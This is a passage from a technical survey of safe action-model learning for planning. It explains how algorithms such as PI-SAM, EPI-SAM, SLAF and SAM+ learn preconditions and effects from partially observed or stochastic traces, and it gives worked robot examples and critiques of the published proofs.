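All these experiments used random masking, which is the easy case. The bound fails if a sensor never reports one of the fluents, because η is then 0. Ge and Juba prove more generally that if the masking never reveals a rule's failures, a world in which the rule always holds and one in which it often fails can produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell them apart. Juba notes that an agent may still be able to work out hidden values from background knowledge. For instance, it may be able to compute a program's hidden internal state from the code and the input. SAM and its extensions start without such knowledge.

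Masking that depends on the state is harder to notice. Juba's example is a survey in which people with unusually high or low incomes are less willing to state them. The answers may look nearly complete even though the most informative ones are missing. The same can happen with the recorder that misses the lamp's value whenever the lamp has just come on. If the lamp is already on in 99% of recorded door openings, the log includes its value before and after each of those openings. Yet η is 0, because the definition also applies to the 1% that start with the lamp off. If few problems require opening the door in the dark, PI-SAM's model will still be useful, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

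A user cannot rule this out by counting the masked values in the log. If the masking is independent of the state, the share of complete pairs in the log is a good estimate of η. Otherwise, the user needs the share among openings that began in the dark, and may not be able to tell from the log which openings those were.

Robots are prone to this kind of masking because they can block their own cameras. Kikaj and colleagues therefore tested their learner under two kinds of occlusion, one covering random parts of the image and the other covering the regions relevant to the action. With the second kind, the robot's arm could block the view of the door after every opening. PI-SAM would then never observe the value of door-open both before and after open-door, and the action would remain unusable however many traces PI-SAM received.

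Whether a blind spot matters also depends on how the learner represents the domain. *Integrated Common Sense Learning and Planning in POMDPs* (Juba, 2016) describes a robot that carries balls between two rooms and cannot see the balls in the other room. If the learner treats every combination of ball and room as a separate fluent, a ball in the next room is invisible before the robot moves there and visible afterwards. PI-SAM never observes the fluent's value both before and after the move, so its learned model allows the robot to enter a room only if the ball is not there. A lifted representation avoids this problem because the move action's only parameters are the two rooms, so its preconditions cannot mention a ball.

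Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021), in *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, assume that an agent always observes the same facts in the same state. For example, it may see whether the light is on only in the room it occupies. For a given state and action, a pair of values is therefore either always visible or never visible, and repeating the action in that state adds nothing. Their learners must learn as much as these limits allow, first what the agent will directly observe after each action, then what it can also infer from the history of earlier actions.

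Le and colleagues also turn to the history when single transitions contain too little information. They suggest choosing between PI-SAM and EPI-SAM according to whether the traces satisfy bounded concealment. With the blocked camera, the door may come back into view a step or two after the robot opens it. PI-SAM ignores that observation because the value right after the action is missing, but EPI-SAM can use it.

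## What can be learned from a gap that spans several actions?

Suppose the robot's arm blocks the camera while the robot opens the door, and the camera doesn't record the lamp again until the robot has gone inside. PI-SAM learns nothing about the lamp from either step. But if the lamp was off before the first action and on after the second, at least one of the two actions must have switched it on.

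An ordinary action model lists definite effects for each action, so it cannot express "at least one of the two". Le and colleagues' EPI-SAM (Extended PI-SAM) therefore records what the traces imply about effects in a logical formula and learns the preconditions separately. It then combines the two into a planning problem whose solutions must work whichever effects are the real ones.

### Clauses about effects

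For every action a and literal ℓ, EPI-SAM has a Boolean variable IsEff(ℓ, a) that is true when ℓ is an effect of a. The formula starts with one clause per action and fluent, ¬IsEff(ℓ, a) ∨ ¬IsEff(¬ℓ, a), because no action makes a fluent both true and false.

EPI-SAM then visits every recorded state in which ℓ is true and looks back to the last earlier state that shows the fluent's value. Between the two lies a gap of k actions, a₁ to aₖ, with the fluent masked in every state along the way. Each gap contributes up to three kinds of IsEff clause:

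- If ℓ was false at the start of the gap, some action in the gap added it: IsEff(ℓ, a₁) ∨ … ∨ IsEff(ℓ, aₖ).
- The last action did not make ℓ false: ¬IsEff(¬ℓ, aₖ).
- If an earlier action aⱼ made ℓ false, a later one made it true again: ¬IsEff(¬ℓ, aⱼ) ∨ IsEff(ℓ, aⱼ₊₁) ∨ … ∨ IsEff(ℓ, aₖ).

When ℓ is false in a state, EPI-SAM does the same with ¬ℓ in place of ℓ. If a trace begins with the fluent masked, the gap reaches back to the start of the trace and only the last two kinds apply. When the gap contains a single action, the first two kinds are SAM's "must be an effect" and "not an effect" rules.

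In the example with the blocked camera, the lamp goes from dark to masked to lit while the robot performs open-door and then enter. Each action could turn the lamp on, turn it off or leave it alone, which gives nine combinations. The clauses leave four:

| Effect of open-door on the lamp | Effect of enter on the lamp | Lamp between the two actions |
|---|---|---|
| turns it on | turns it on | lit |
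| turns it on | none | lit |
| none | turns it on | dark |
| turns it off | turns it on | dark |

Le and colleagues prove that every action model consistent with the traces satisfies the formula, and that every way of satisfying the formula gives the effects of at least one consistent model. Each gap can be considered separately because, once the lamp's value is recorded, nothing that happened earlier can affect its later values.

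### Preconditions by contradiction

Like its predecessors, EPI-SAM starts by assuming that every action has all literals as preconditions. It removes a literal ℓ from the preconditions of an action a as soon as ℓ is false in one recorded state before a. Unlike PI-SAM, it does not also require the value of ℓ after the action.

This shortcut would be unsafe for PI-SAM, because its model has to predict one value for the lamp. EPI-SAM's formula doesn't specify whether open-door lights the lamp, so the planner has to allow for both outcomes. A robot can therefore plan to open the door in the dark if its only goal is an open door, but it will find no plan if the goal also requires the lamp to be off.

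From the four masked openings of the door, EPI-SAM therefore learns the real action, without the superfluous precondition ¬inside that PI-SAM kept.

EPI-SAM also deletes preconditions through proof by contradiction, which helps when the value just before the action is missing. Take two traces:

1. The lamp is dark, the robot takes the key, the lamp's value is masked, and the robot opens the door.
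2. The robot takes the key, and the lamp is dark afterwards.

EPI-SAM deletes light-on from the preconditions of open-door, even though no trace shows the lamp when the robot opens the door. If open-door required light-on, the lamp would have been lit when the robot opened the door in the first trace, so take-key must have switched it on. But the lamp is dark after take-key in the second trace, so take-key does not switch it on.

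To test whether a could require ℓ, the algorithm copies the traces and sets ℓ to true in every state before a. It then searches for actions that are irrelevant to ℓ, meaning that in the copy ℓ is true after one occurrence of the action and false after another. If an action that always has the same effects set ℓ, then ℓ would have the same value after every occurrence, so an irrelevant action must not change ℓ. Here, assuming that a requires ℓ makes take-key irrelevant, because the lamp is now lit after one occurrence of take-key and dark after another.

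The value must be the same before and after an irrelevant action. If the copy shows two different values, EPI-SAM has found a contradiction and deletes ℓ. If the earlier value is masked, EPI-SAM fills it in from the later one and removes the step from the copy. The filled-in value may then show that another action is irrelevant, so EPI-SAM repeats the search until it finds a contradiction or no irrelevant actions remain.

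A general logic solver could run the same test, but this procedure takes only polynomial time. It works because each fluent can be analyzed separately. As long as effects are unconditional, an action's effect on the lamp is independent of its effect on the door.

### Planning for every possibility

The last part of EPI-SAM turns the results into a conformant planning problem, in which a planner must find one fixed action sequence that works in every situation left open. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a conformant plan as one that is a classical plan from every possible initial state. EPI-SAM fits its uncertainty about effects into this definition by treating it as uncertainty about the initial state:

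- The fluents are the original ones plus a hidden fluent for every IsEff variable. With 5 actions and 20 fluents, there are 200 hidden fluents.
- The initial state gives the original fluents their known values. The hidden fluents can have any values that satisfy the clauses.
- Each action that occurs in the traces has its learned preconditions. All its effects are conditional: if the hidden fluent for IsEff(ℓ, a) is true, then a makes ℓ true.
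- The goal is unchanged.

Each possible initial state thus represents one set of effects that the traces allow. No action changes a hidden fluent, so the true set stays the same throughout the plan.

Three traces show what this achieves. The recorder captures has-key, door-open and inside throughout, and the robot carries the key in every trace. Only the lamp's value is sometimes missing:

| Trace | Actions | Recorded values of the lamp |
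|---|---|---|
| A | open-door, enter | dark, ?, lit |
| B | enter | lit, ? |
| C | enter | dark, ? |

No transition here includes the lamp's value both before and after the action, so PI-SAM keeps light-on and ¬light-on as preconditions of both actions and permits neither action. EPI-SAM deletes both literals from the preconditions of enter because the robot entered once with the lamp lit and once with it dark. It keeps ¬light-on as a precondition of open-door.

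Now suppose the robot is outside the shut door with the key, the lamp is dark, and the goal is to be inside with the lamp lit. The plan of open-door followed by enter satisfies all the learned preconditions. Trace A is consistent with the four combinations of effects in the earlier table, and the lamp ends up lit under each of them. The plan is therefore safe, even though the traces don't determine which of the two actions lights the lamp.

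If trace C had also recorded the lamp as dark after the robot entered, that would settle the matter, because enter could then not be what lights it. The clause from trace A would leave open-door as the only candidate. (PI-SAM would learn something too, since trace C would then contain a complete pair. It would permit enter in the dark, but still not open-door.)

The same reasoning works for recorders that defeat PI-SAM, such as the lamp sensor that reports only at every second step. If the traces vary enough, the sensor will report the lamp's state before a given action in some traces and after it in others, and EPI-SAM can work out the effects from gaps of two actions. A recorder that hides the lamp whenever it has just come on also does little harm, provided the lamp is still lit when the recorder next captures it. EPI-SAM still cannot learn about a fluent that no trace shows.

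A robot that cannot observe anything while acting can only follow a fixed sequence of actions. If it can observe, almost the same translation gives a contingent planning problem, whose solution is a tree that branches on what the robot observes. Suppose the traces do not show whether open-door lights the lamp, and the room has a switch inside that the robot may press only in the dark. The robot starts outside in the dark, and the goal is to have the lamp lit. No fixed sequence works in both cases, because the robot must press the switch if opening the door leaves the lamp dark and must not press it otherwise. In a contingent plan, the robot opens the door, enters, looks at the lamp, and presses the switch only if the lamp is dark.

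### What the extra reasoning costs

Le and colleagues state three theorems about EPI-SAM, which say that its plans are safe, that it learns in polynomial time, and that its output is the strongest safe action model. Safety follows from how they build the planning problem. The real effects satisfy the clauses, and the learned preconditions include all the real ones, so a plan that works for every set of effects the clauses allow also works in the real domain.

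EPI-SAM's learning time is O(|A| · |F| · Σₐ |T(a)|), which is PI-SAM's time multiplied by the number of actions. With 5 actions, 20 fluents and 1,000 transitions, EPI-SAM takes about 100,000 steps instead of 20,000. Under bounded concealment, it also has PI-SAM's guarantee of approximate completeness.

The planning can take much more computation. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) compares how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists. For classical planning the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. For conformant planning it is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory can grow exponentially, even if every action is deterministic. Contingent planning with partial observations is harder still, and its running time can grow doubly exponentially.

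The complexity jumps because a conformant planner has to track the set of states that might be the current one. With n fluents there are 2ⁿ states, but 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) proved the EXPSPACE result and showed that the problem drops back to PSPACE when each action's effects are deterministic and the same in every state. EPI-SAM's planning problems do not formally qualify for this exception, because their actions' effects depend on the hidden fluents.

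EPI-SAM's conformant problems have a special structure that neither paper discusses, and the general result is far too pessimistic for them. In any one possible world, an action has the same effects every time, so only its last occurrence in a sequence can affect the final state. The planner therefore needs to remember only the order in which it last used each action. With 5 actions there are 326 such orders, including the empty one, however many fluents the domain has. A planner can store such an order in polynomial memory, and can check a precondition by going through the possible worlds one at a time. Deciding whether EPI-SAM's conformant problem has a solution is thus in PSPACE, the same class as classical planning.

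We can infer little about running times from this, since PSPACE problems can be very slow to solve and a general conformant planner may not exploit the structure. Le and colleagues report no experiments that measure planning time.

### Could a safe planner solve more?

The theorem on strength is that no safe action model can solve a problem that EPI-SAM's cannot. Le and colleagues also make the broader, false claim that any algorithm that solves a problem EPI-SAM cannot solve must be unsafe. The following counterexample is not in their paper but is small enough to check by hand.

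Remove traces B and C from the example, which leaves only trace A: dark, open-door, masked, enter, lit. The lamp is the only fluent that needs attention, because the recorder captured the others in full. EPI-SAM tests the two possible preconditions of enter that concern the lamp:

1. Could enter require light-on? If so, the lamp was lit between the two actions. That is consistent with the trace, because open-door may have switched it on. EPI-SAM keeps light-on.
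2. Could enter require ¬light-on? If so, the lamp was still dark between the two actions. That is also consistent, because enter may have switched it on. EPI-SAM keeps ¬light-on.

No state contains both literals, so EPI-SAM's planning problem never permits enter and the robot cannot get inside.

But suppose the new problem starts in the same state as trace A, and the goal is to be inside with the lamp lit. The robot can repeat open-door and then enter. Since actions always have the same effects, it will pass through the same states as before, including the one nobody recorded, and reach the same result. For the lamp, 16 models are consistent with the trace. In four of them enter requires the lamp to be lit, in four it requires the lamp to be dark, and in eight it requires neither. The plan works in all 16, because open-door must have lit the lamp if enter requires it lit, and must have left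 it dark if enter requires it dark.

It is therefore safe for a planner to repeat the actions in a recorded trace when a new problem starts in the same state and the trace shows that the goal holds at the end. Here, such a planner solves a problem that EPI-SAM cannot. The comparison is fair because Stern and Juba defined the task as producing a safe plan from traces, and learning an action model is only one way to do that.

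The narrower theorem still holds because it compares EPI-SAM only with action models that specify separately where each action is allowed. Such a model must permit or forbid the enter action in a state regardless of how the robot got there, even though the plan succeeds only because open-door comes first. The real action might be impossible in the dark or impossible in the light, so a safe model must forbid it in both.

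With complete records, the two claims coincide. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* proves that the cautious model SAM returns is consistent with the traces. A plan that works in all consistent models therefore works in SAM's model too, so the planner can find it. This argument fails when values are missing, because the cautious model forbids the enter action while the trace shows the robot entering, so the model is no longer consistent with the trace.

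The loss arises because EPI-SAM keeps uncertainty about effects in the formula but reduces uncertainty about preconditions to a fixed list. This drops the connection between them, namely that enter can require a lit lamp only if open-door lights it. A planner could keep the connection by also treating "is a precondition" as a hidden fluent. The loss is probably small in practice, because seeing the lamp once lit and once dark before enter is enough to make the action usable, and repeating a trace helps only with problems that start in a recorded state.

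### EPI-SAM*, the version in the experiments

EPI-SAM*, the simplified version in the comparison with FAMA, uses EPI-SAM's preconditions and lists only the effects that the clauses entail. It tests whether ℓ is an effect of a by adding ¬IsEff(ℓ, a) to the formula. If the formula becomes contradictory, ℓ must be an effect of a. The paper's description has "satisfiable" here, but only a contradiction would justify the inference.

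Traces A, B and C show why the result is unsafe. The clauses don't prove that open-door lights the lamp, or that enter does, so EPI-SAM* lists no effect on the lamp for either action. It also permits open-door in the dark, and enter whether the lamp is on or off. Its model therefore predicts that the lamp will still be off after a robot opens the door in the dark and goes in. If the goal is to be inside with the lamp off, the planner will return that plan, and it will fail.

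EPI-SAM* nevertheless had perfect precision in every test. Precision for preconditions does not depend on the predicted effects, and leaving out a real effect lowers recall, not precision. A learned model can therefore have perfect precision and still produce plans that do not reach their goals.

### An earlier way to keep every consistent model

The idea of storing all the possibilities in one formula predates EPI-SAM. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* introduced Simultaneous Learning and Filtering (SLAF), which updates a formula after each action and observation. The formula describes every combination of action model and current state that could have produced the observations so far.

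One version of SLAF handles actions that always succeed, as in the traces for SAM. For each fluent, it maintains the possible explanations for the fluent being true now, the possible explanations for it being false, and what it has learned about the actions. For example, if the lamp is lit after the robot opens the door, either open-door lit it or it was already lit and open-door didn't change it. The explanations grow longer with each step until an observation settles the fluent's value. SLAF then adds the explanation for that value to what it has learned about the actions and starts again. If every fluent is observed at least once every k steps, the formula's size is at most proportional to |F| · |A|ᵏ, a bound that grows exponentially with k but doesn't depend on the length of the trace.

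SLAF includes preconditions in its formula, so it preserves the connection that EPI-SAM drops. Applied to trace A, it yields the clause that if enter requires a lit lamp, then open-door lights the lamp. A planner that looked for plans valid in every model SLAF keeps could thus find the plan that EPI-SAM misses.

In the SLAF experiments, a logic solver instead picked a single model consistent with the formula, to be used for planning. In a block-stacking domain with 209 fluents and 1,000 random actions, extracting one model took about 19 times as long as maintaining the formula. The solver tended to return models without preconditions, since successful actions never rule those out. The experimenters therefore added a rule that if an action makes a fluent true, the fluent must be false before the action can be taken. This rule does not always hold, and they found that the learned preconditions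 were often inaccurate. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* acknowledges that plans made this way may fail, and recommends that the agent observe the outcome, update the formula and plan again.

SLAF and EPI-SAM start from much the same information, but SLAF's planner requires a plan to work in only one consistent model, while EPI-SAM's requires it to work in all of them. SLAF's approach therefore suits an agent that can safely fail and retry. Both methods assume that an action has the same effects every time, so neither could handle a worn sensor that lights the lamp only nine times in ten.

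## What can safety mean when an action's outcome is random?

With the worn sensor, a lamp that stays dark after open-door no longer proves that the action cannot light it. Juba and Stern's SAM+ algorithm extends SAM to domains with random effects. It keeps SAM's certainty about preconditions but not about effects.

SAM's "not a precondition" rule still holds when outcomes are random, because chance affects what an action does, not whether it is possible. If the robot once opened the door in the dark, then opening the door does not require light, whatever happened next. The "must be an effect" rule holds in a weaker form. Only actions change the world, so if the lamp comes on during open-door, then open-door can light it, but may not always do so. The "not an effect" rule no longer holds.

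Even a large set of traces can miss a rare outcome. If the sensor worked only one time in a hundred, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the lamp stayed off through 100 openings. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that no finite number of samples can rule out an outcome whose probability may be arbitrarily small. A learner can only put an upper bound on that probability.

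### A language for random effects

Younes and Littman (2004), in *PPDDL1.0*, extended PDDL with effects that occur with stated probabilities. The language, short for Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, served the first probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition. In PPDDL, the worn sensor becomes the effect

(probabilistic 0.9 (light-on))

which means that the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 and that otherwise nothing changes. Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, give the example of an agent that defuses a bomb by dunking a package in a toilet. Each dunk clogs the toilet with probability 0.05, and the goal is a defused bomb and a working toilet. Once the toilet is clogged the goal is out of reach, so replanning after the accident does not help.

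A PPDDL domain describes a Markov decision process (MDP), which assigns to every state and action a probability distribution over next states. A fixed sequence of actions may no longer be enough, because the best next action can depend on how the earlier ones turned out. The planner therefore returns a policy, which specifies an action for each state the robot might reach. To follow the policy, the robot has to observe the state after each action, which was unnecessary when a safe model predicted every state exactly.

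A completely general distribution over next states would be far too large to learn. Ten fluents give 1,024 states, so a domain with five actions would need 5 × 1,024 × 1,023 numbers, or about 5.2 million. Juba and Stern therefore assume independent effects. For each action a and literal ℓ there is one probability p(ℓ), the chance that a makes ℓ true when it was false before. If E is the set of literals that a could make true in the current state, then the probability that exactly the subset E′ becomes true is

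∏ p(ℓ) over ℓ in E′ × ∏ (1 − p(ℓ)) over ℓ in E but not in E′.

Suppose that open-door lights the lamp with probability 0.9 and, independently, the key gets stuck in the lock with probability 0.2. The probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that the lamp comes on and the robot keeps its key, 0.18 that the lamp comes on but the key gets stuck, 0.08 that the lamp stays off and the robot keeps its key, and 0.02 that the lamp stays off and the key gets stuck.

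This assumption reduces the 5.2 million numbers to 2|F||A| = 100, one for each literal and action. Each number also gets more data, because every opening in the dark counts as evidence about the lamp, wherever the robot was standing and whatever else was true. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses the same kind of structure in a related setting, with a separate range of probabilities learned for each component of the state. In their experiments, this can reduce the data needed by orders of magnitude.

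The assumption fails if one random event changes several facts together. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) handles this case with a different algorithm. The assumption also fails if a probability depends on the rest of the state. Suppose a robot that goes out without an umbrella gets wet 90% of the time in rain and never in dry weather. If it rains on half the days, SAM+ will pool all the outings and estimate the probability of getting wet at about 45%, which is wrong in both kinds of weather. Juba and Stern expect that SAM+ can be extended to cases where each probability depends on only a few fluents.

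### From exact predictions to intervals

SAM+ learns a range for each probability. Models of this kind date back to 1973. Delgado, Sanner and colleagues give three reasons to use them in *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*: experts may disagree about a probability, data may be scarce, or the probability may change over time. In their example of a traffic light controller, the share of cars that turn at a junction varies with the hour and the season. SAM+ uses ranges because data is scarce; the true probabilities are fixed but unknown.

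Juba and Stern added such ranges to PPDDL. The resulting interval model has ordinary preconditions, but an effect such as light-on comes with an interval such as [0.7, 1]. Write K(ℓ, a) for the learned interval and p*(ℓ, a) for the real probability that a makes ℓ true when it was false. An interval model M is safe if every action it permits is applicable in the real domain and

p*(ℓ, a) ∈ K(ℓ, a) for every action a and literal ℓ.

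If every interval is a single point, either 0 or 1, this definition of safety is the same as the one for deterministic domains. A model whose intervals all run from 0 to 1 is safe but gives the planner no information, much like a deterministic model that forbids every action.

If an interval model is safe, a planner can work out a success rate that a policy will achieve even if every probability takes the least favourable value in its interval. The policy may still fail to reach its goal on a particular run, for example if the lamp fails when the robot needs it.

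### How SAM+ computes the intervals

SAM+ finds preconditions as SAM does, by keeping the literals that were true in every recorded state before the action. It learns effects by counting. For an action a and a literal ℓ, let n be the number of recorded transitions in which a occurred and ℓ was false beforehand, and let k be the number of those in which ℓ was true afterwards. SAM+ ignores transitions in which ℓ was already true, because they look the same whether or not a would have made ℓ true.

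The interval depends on how often ℓ became true and on δ′, the chance of error allowed for that one interval:

| In the n relevant transitions, ℓ became true | Learned interval |
|---|---|
| always (k = n) | [1 − ln(1/δ′)/n, 1] |
| sometimes | k/n ± √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)) |
| never (k = 0) | [0, ln(1/δ′)/n] |

SAM+ clips each interval to [0, 1]. If n is 0, the interval is all of [0, 1]. That interval is uninformative but harmless, because ℓ was then true before every recorded use of the action. SAM+ therefore keeps ℓ as a precondition, so the model never permits the action in a state where the interval would matter.

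All of this takes one pass through the T transitions and runs in O((T + |A|)|F|) time, so 10,000 transitions over 10 fluents take on the order of 100,000 steps.

To make all the intervals correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, Juba and Stern set δ′ = δ/(2|F||A|). With 10 fluents, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, δ′ is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and the formulas give:

| Relevant transitions n | "Sometimes": half-width | "Always": lower end | "Never": upper end |
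|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.9924 | 0.0076 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.99924 | 0.00076 |

If the lamp came on in 90 of 100 dark openings, the interval for its probability of coming on is 0.9 ± 0.20, or 0.70 to 1 because a probability can't exceed 1. With 900 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 0.836 and 0.964. Reducing the half-width by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many transitions, whereas the "always" and "never" intervals shrink by that factor with only 10 times as many.

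SAM+ needs more data than SAM even when an effect is certain. SAM learns from a single transition that open-door opens the door. SAM+ is not told in advance which effects are certain, so after the door has opened in 100 out of 100 attempts, its model still allows for a probability of opening as low as 0.924. Likewise, if the robot never dropped its key in 100 openings, the model allows for a probability of up to 0.076 that it will drop the key next time.

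Two slips in the paper could mislead anyone who implements SAM+. As printed, the "always" formula applies when ℓ stayed true in every transition where it was already true. The condition should instead cover the transitions where ℓ was false. Opening the door never switches the lamp off, so the lamp would meet the printed condition even if it came on in only 90 of the 100 openings that began with it off. The formula would then give an interval from 0.924 to 1, which excludes the true value of 0.9.

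In the formulas, a smaller δ gives wider intervals, because δ is the chance of error that the user tolerates. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005, for example, raises the half-width after 100 transitions from 0.20 to 0.25. The paper also states, incorrectly, that increasing δ widens the intervals.

### Why the intervals are probably all correct

Under the safety theorem, every action that the SAM+ model permits is applicable in the real domain, whatever the value of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training traces, every real effect probability also lies inside its learned interval.

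The δ here refers to the training data as a whole, not to how often an action goes wrong. If many users each collected their own traces and set δ to 0.05, at most about one in twenty would get a model with any incorrect interval.

The "never" formula holds because an effect with probability at least ε fails to appear in n transitions with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ′ gives ε = ln(1/δ′)/n, the upper end of the interval. The "always" formula follows from the same argument, applied to the chance that the effect does not occur.

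For the "sometimes" formula, each dark opening adds 1 to a running total if the lamp comes on and 0 if it does not, minus the true probability that it comes on. If that probability is 0.9, each opening adds either 0.1 or −0.9, and the expected addition is zero regardless of what happened earlier. A running total with this property is called a martingale. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a total can drift, so after n transitions the observed fraction k/n differs from the true probability by more than γ with probability at most 2e^(−2γ²n). Setting this bound equal to δ′ and solving for γ gives the half-width.

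A union bound completes the proof. There are 2|F||A| intervals, and each is wrong with probability at most δ/(2|F||A|), so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ, even if the errors are not independent. Without the division by 2|F||A|, the half-width after 100 transitions would be 0.14 instead of 0.20. The half-width grows slowly in larger domains because it depends on |F||A| only through the square root of a logarithm. Going from 10 to 20 fluents widens the "sometimes" intervals by 4%.

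The inequality assumes that n is fixed in advance, but in real traces n can depend on the outcomes. A robot that needs light may shut the door and open it again whenever the lamp fails, so a run of failures leads to more openings. Juba and Stern respond that n is a stopping time, meaning that whether the trace continues depends only on what has already happened. They then apply the inequality as if n were fixed.

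This step is not justified for the "sometimes" formula. Kueffner and colleagues found the same flaw in most earlier work on a related problem, in which a program keeps sampling until its interval is narrow enough. The observed fraction fluctuates around the true one, and with the usual intervals it will eventually stray far enough that the interval misses the true value. A rule that stops sampling at that moment is certain to produce a wrong interval. That rule is also a stopping time, and Juba and Stern's definition of a trace allows it, since a trace can end on any condition that depends on its history.

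Natural stopping rules are much less dangerous than this one. For example, if every trace ends when the lamp comes on, the formula remains valid, because an unusually high or low fraction requires an unusually small or large number of attempts. The "always" and "never" formulas hold under any stopping rule. If the real probability is p, the "never" interval can be wrong only if the effect failed to appear in more than ln(1/δ′)/p transitions in a row from the start. The chance of that is at most δ′, no matter when the trace ends.

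A user can repair the "sometimes" formula by dividing δ′ again by the largest number of relevant transitions the traces could contain. If that number is 10,000, the half-width after 100 transitions grows from 0.20 to 0.30. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, intervals designed to hold at every sample size simultaneously. In their own setting, where the program chooses what to sample, their implementation needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art.

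SAM+'s intervals are also wider than they need to be. They combine Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound, an approach that Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe as standard for learning MDPs but naive. In their experiments, better statistics and knowledge of the MDP's structure together reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude. One alternative is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses it because it is typically tighter. For a lamp that came on in 90 of 100 openings, it runs from about 0.76 to 0.97 at the same δ′, compared with 0.70 to 1 for SAM+. The improvement is much smaller for an effect that never appears in 100 transitions, where the upper limit is 0.073 instead of 0.076. Clopper–Pearson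 intervals also assume a fixed n.

### Fetching coffee in the rain

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) applies SAM+ to a robot that fetches coffee on a rainy day. The domain has five fluents (in-office, has-umbrella, is-wet, has-coffee and user-has-coffee) and seven actions, although the text gives the number as six. If the robot walks between the office and the shop without an umbrella, it gets wet with probability 0.9 each way. It starts in the office, dry, without an umbrella or coffee. The goal is for the user to have coffee and the robot to be dry.

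There are four different traces:

1. The robot leaves without an umbrella and gets wet.
2. It leaves without an umbrella and stays dry, buys coffee, and gets wet on the way back.
3. It leaves without an umbrella, buys coffee, returns still dry and delivers the coffee.
4. It takes the umbrella, leaves, buys coffee, returns and delivers the coffee.

(The printed table has the robot returning with an umbrella in the third trace, although it does not have one. The later calculations count this as a return without an umbrella.)

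In the first three traces, the robot leaves without an umbrella from the same state each time. SAM+ therefore lists all five literals of that state as preconditions: in-office, ¬has-umbrella, ¬is-wet, ¬has-coffee and ¬user-has-coffee. Only in-office and ¬has-umbrella are real preconditions. For example, the learned model doesn't allow a robot that is already wet to leave without an umbrella, although the real action does.

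For the effects, Juba and Stern set δ to 0.1. They use this value for each interval instead of dividing it among them, and apply the "sometimes" formula even to effects that always occurred. With one copy of each trace, the robot leaves without an umbrella three times and gets wet once, so the learned probability of getting wet is 1/3 ± 0.71, which is cut to the full range from 0 to 1. With 100 copies of each trace, the half-width falls to 0.07.

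The next table shows the intervals for leaving without an umbrella. The last column covers a more realistic mix of traces and uses the three formulas with the correction the theorem requires, δ′ = 0.1/(2 × 5 × 7) ≈ 0.0014.

| Effect | Real probability | One copy of each trace | 100 copies of each | Realistic mix, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬in-office | 1 | 0.29 to 1 | 0.93 to 1 | 0.993 to 1 |
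| is-wet | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| has-umbrella, has-coffee or user-has-coffee (each) | 0 | 0 to 0.77 | 0 to 0.008 | 0 to 0.007 |

With 100 copies of each trace, the interval for getting wet is narrow but excludes the real value of 0.9. The equal numbers of copies cause this error, because a robot that set out 300 times without an umbrella would get wet on leaving about 270 times, not 100. The omitted correction would widen the interval only to about 0.22 to 0.44. Juba and Stern acknowledge that equal numbers may be unrealistic and also consider 895 copies of the first trace, 95 of the second, 10 of the third and 1,000 of the fourth. The robot then gets wet in 895 of 1,000 departures without an umbrella, and the interval contains the real value.

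Even in this larger data set, the robot walks back without an umbrella only 105 times, because it usually gets wet on the way out and the trace ends there. It gets wet on 95 of these returns. The corrected interval for getting wet on the way back is 0.72 to 1, about twice as wide as the interval for leaving, although the true risk is the same for both actions.

An operator could easily repeat the error with equal numbers in practice, for instance by keeping only the traces that reached the goal. This would break the guarantee of SAM+, which assumes that the traces are a fair sample of what happens, but not that of SAM, which is safe on any set of correct transitions. Of the 1,000 departures without an umbrella, only the 10 in the third trace lead to the goal. If the operator discards the rest, the robot never gets wet in the remaining traces, and SAM+ learns an interval from 0 to 0.66. Juba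 and Stern note that the training traces need not all achieve the goal. The failures must stay in the data because SAM+ needs them to estimate how often the robot gets wet.

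## How well do plans made with uncertain probabilities perform?

With an interval model, a policy has no single success rate. It has one for every choice of probabilities inside the intervals, and Juba and Stern judge it by the lowest. The planner therefore looks for the policy π that attains

max over policies π of [ min over models M inside the intervals of Pr(π reaches the goal in M) ].

This value is called the maximin success probability. If all of SAM+'s intervals are correct, the robot's real chance of reaching the goal is at least this high.

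### Planning for the worst case

Buffet and Aberdeen's *Robust Planning with (L)RTDP* gives a small example of why a planner should not simply use the middle of each probability interval. An agent chooses between two actions and repeats its choice until it reaches the goal. The first action works with probability 0.3 and has a cost of 1 per attempt. The second works with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and has a cost of 0.9 when it fails and 0.8 when it works. At the middle value of 0.3, the second action has the lower expected cost, 2.90 against 3.33. But if its true probability is 0.1, its expected cost is 8.90. A worst-case planner picks the first action, which has an expected cost of 3.33 regardless of the second action's true probability.

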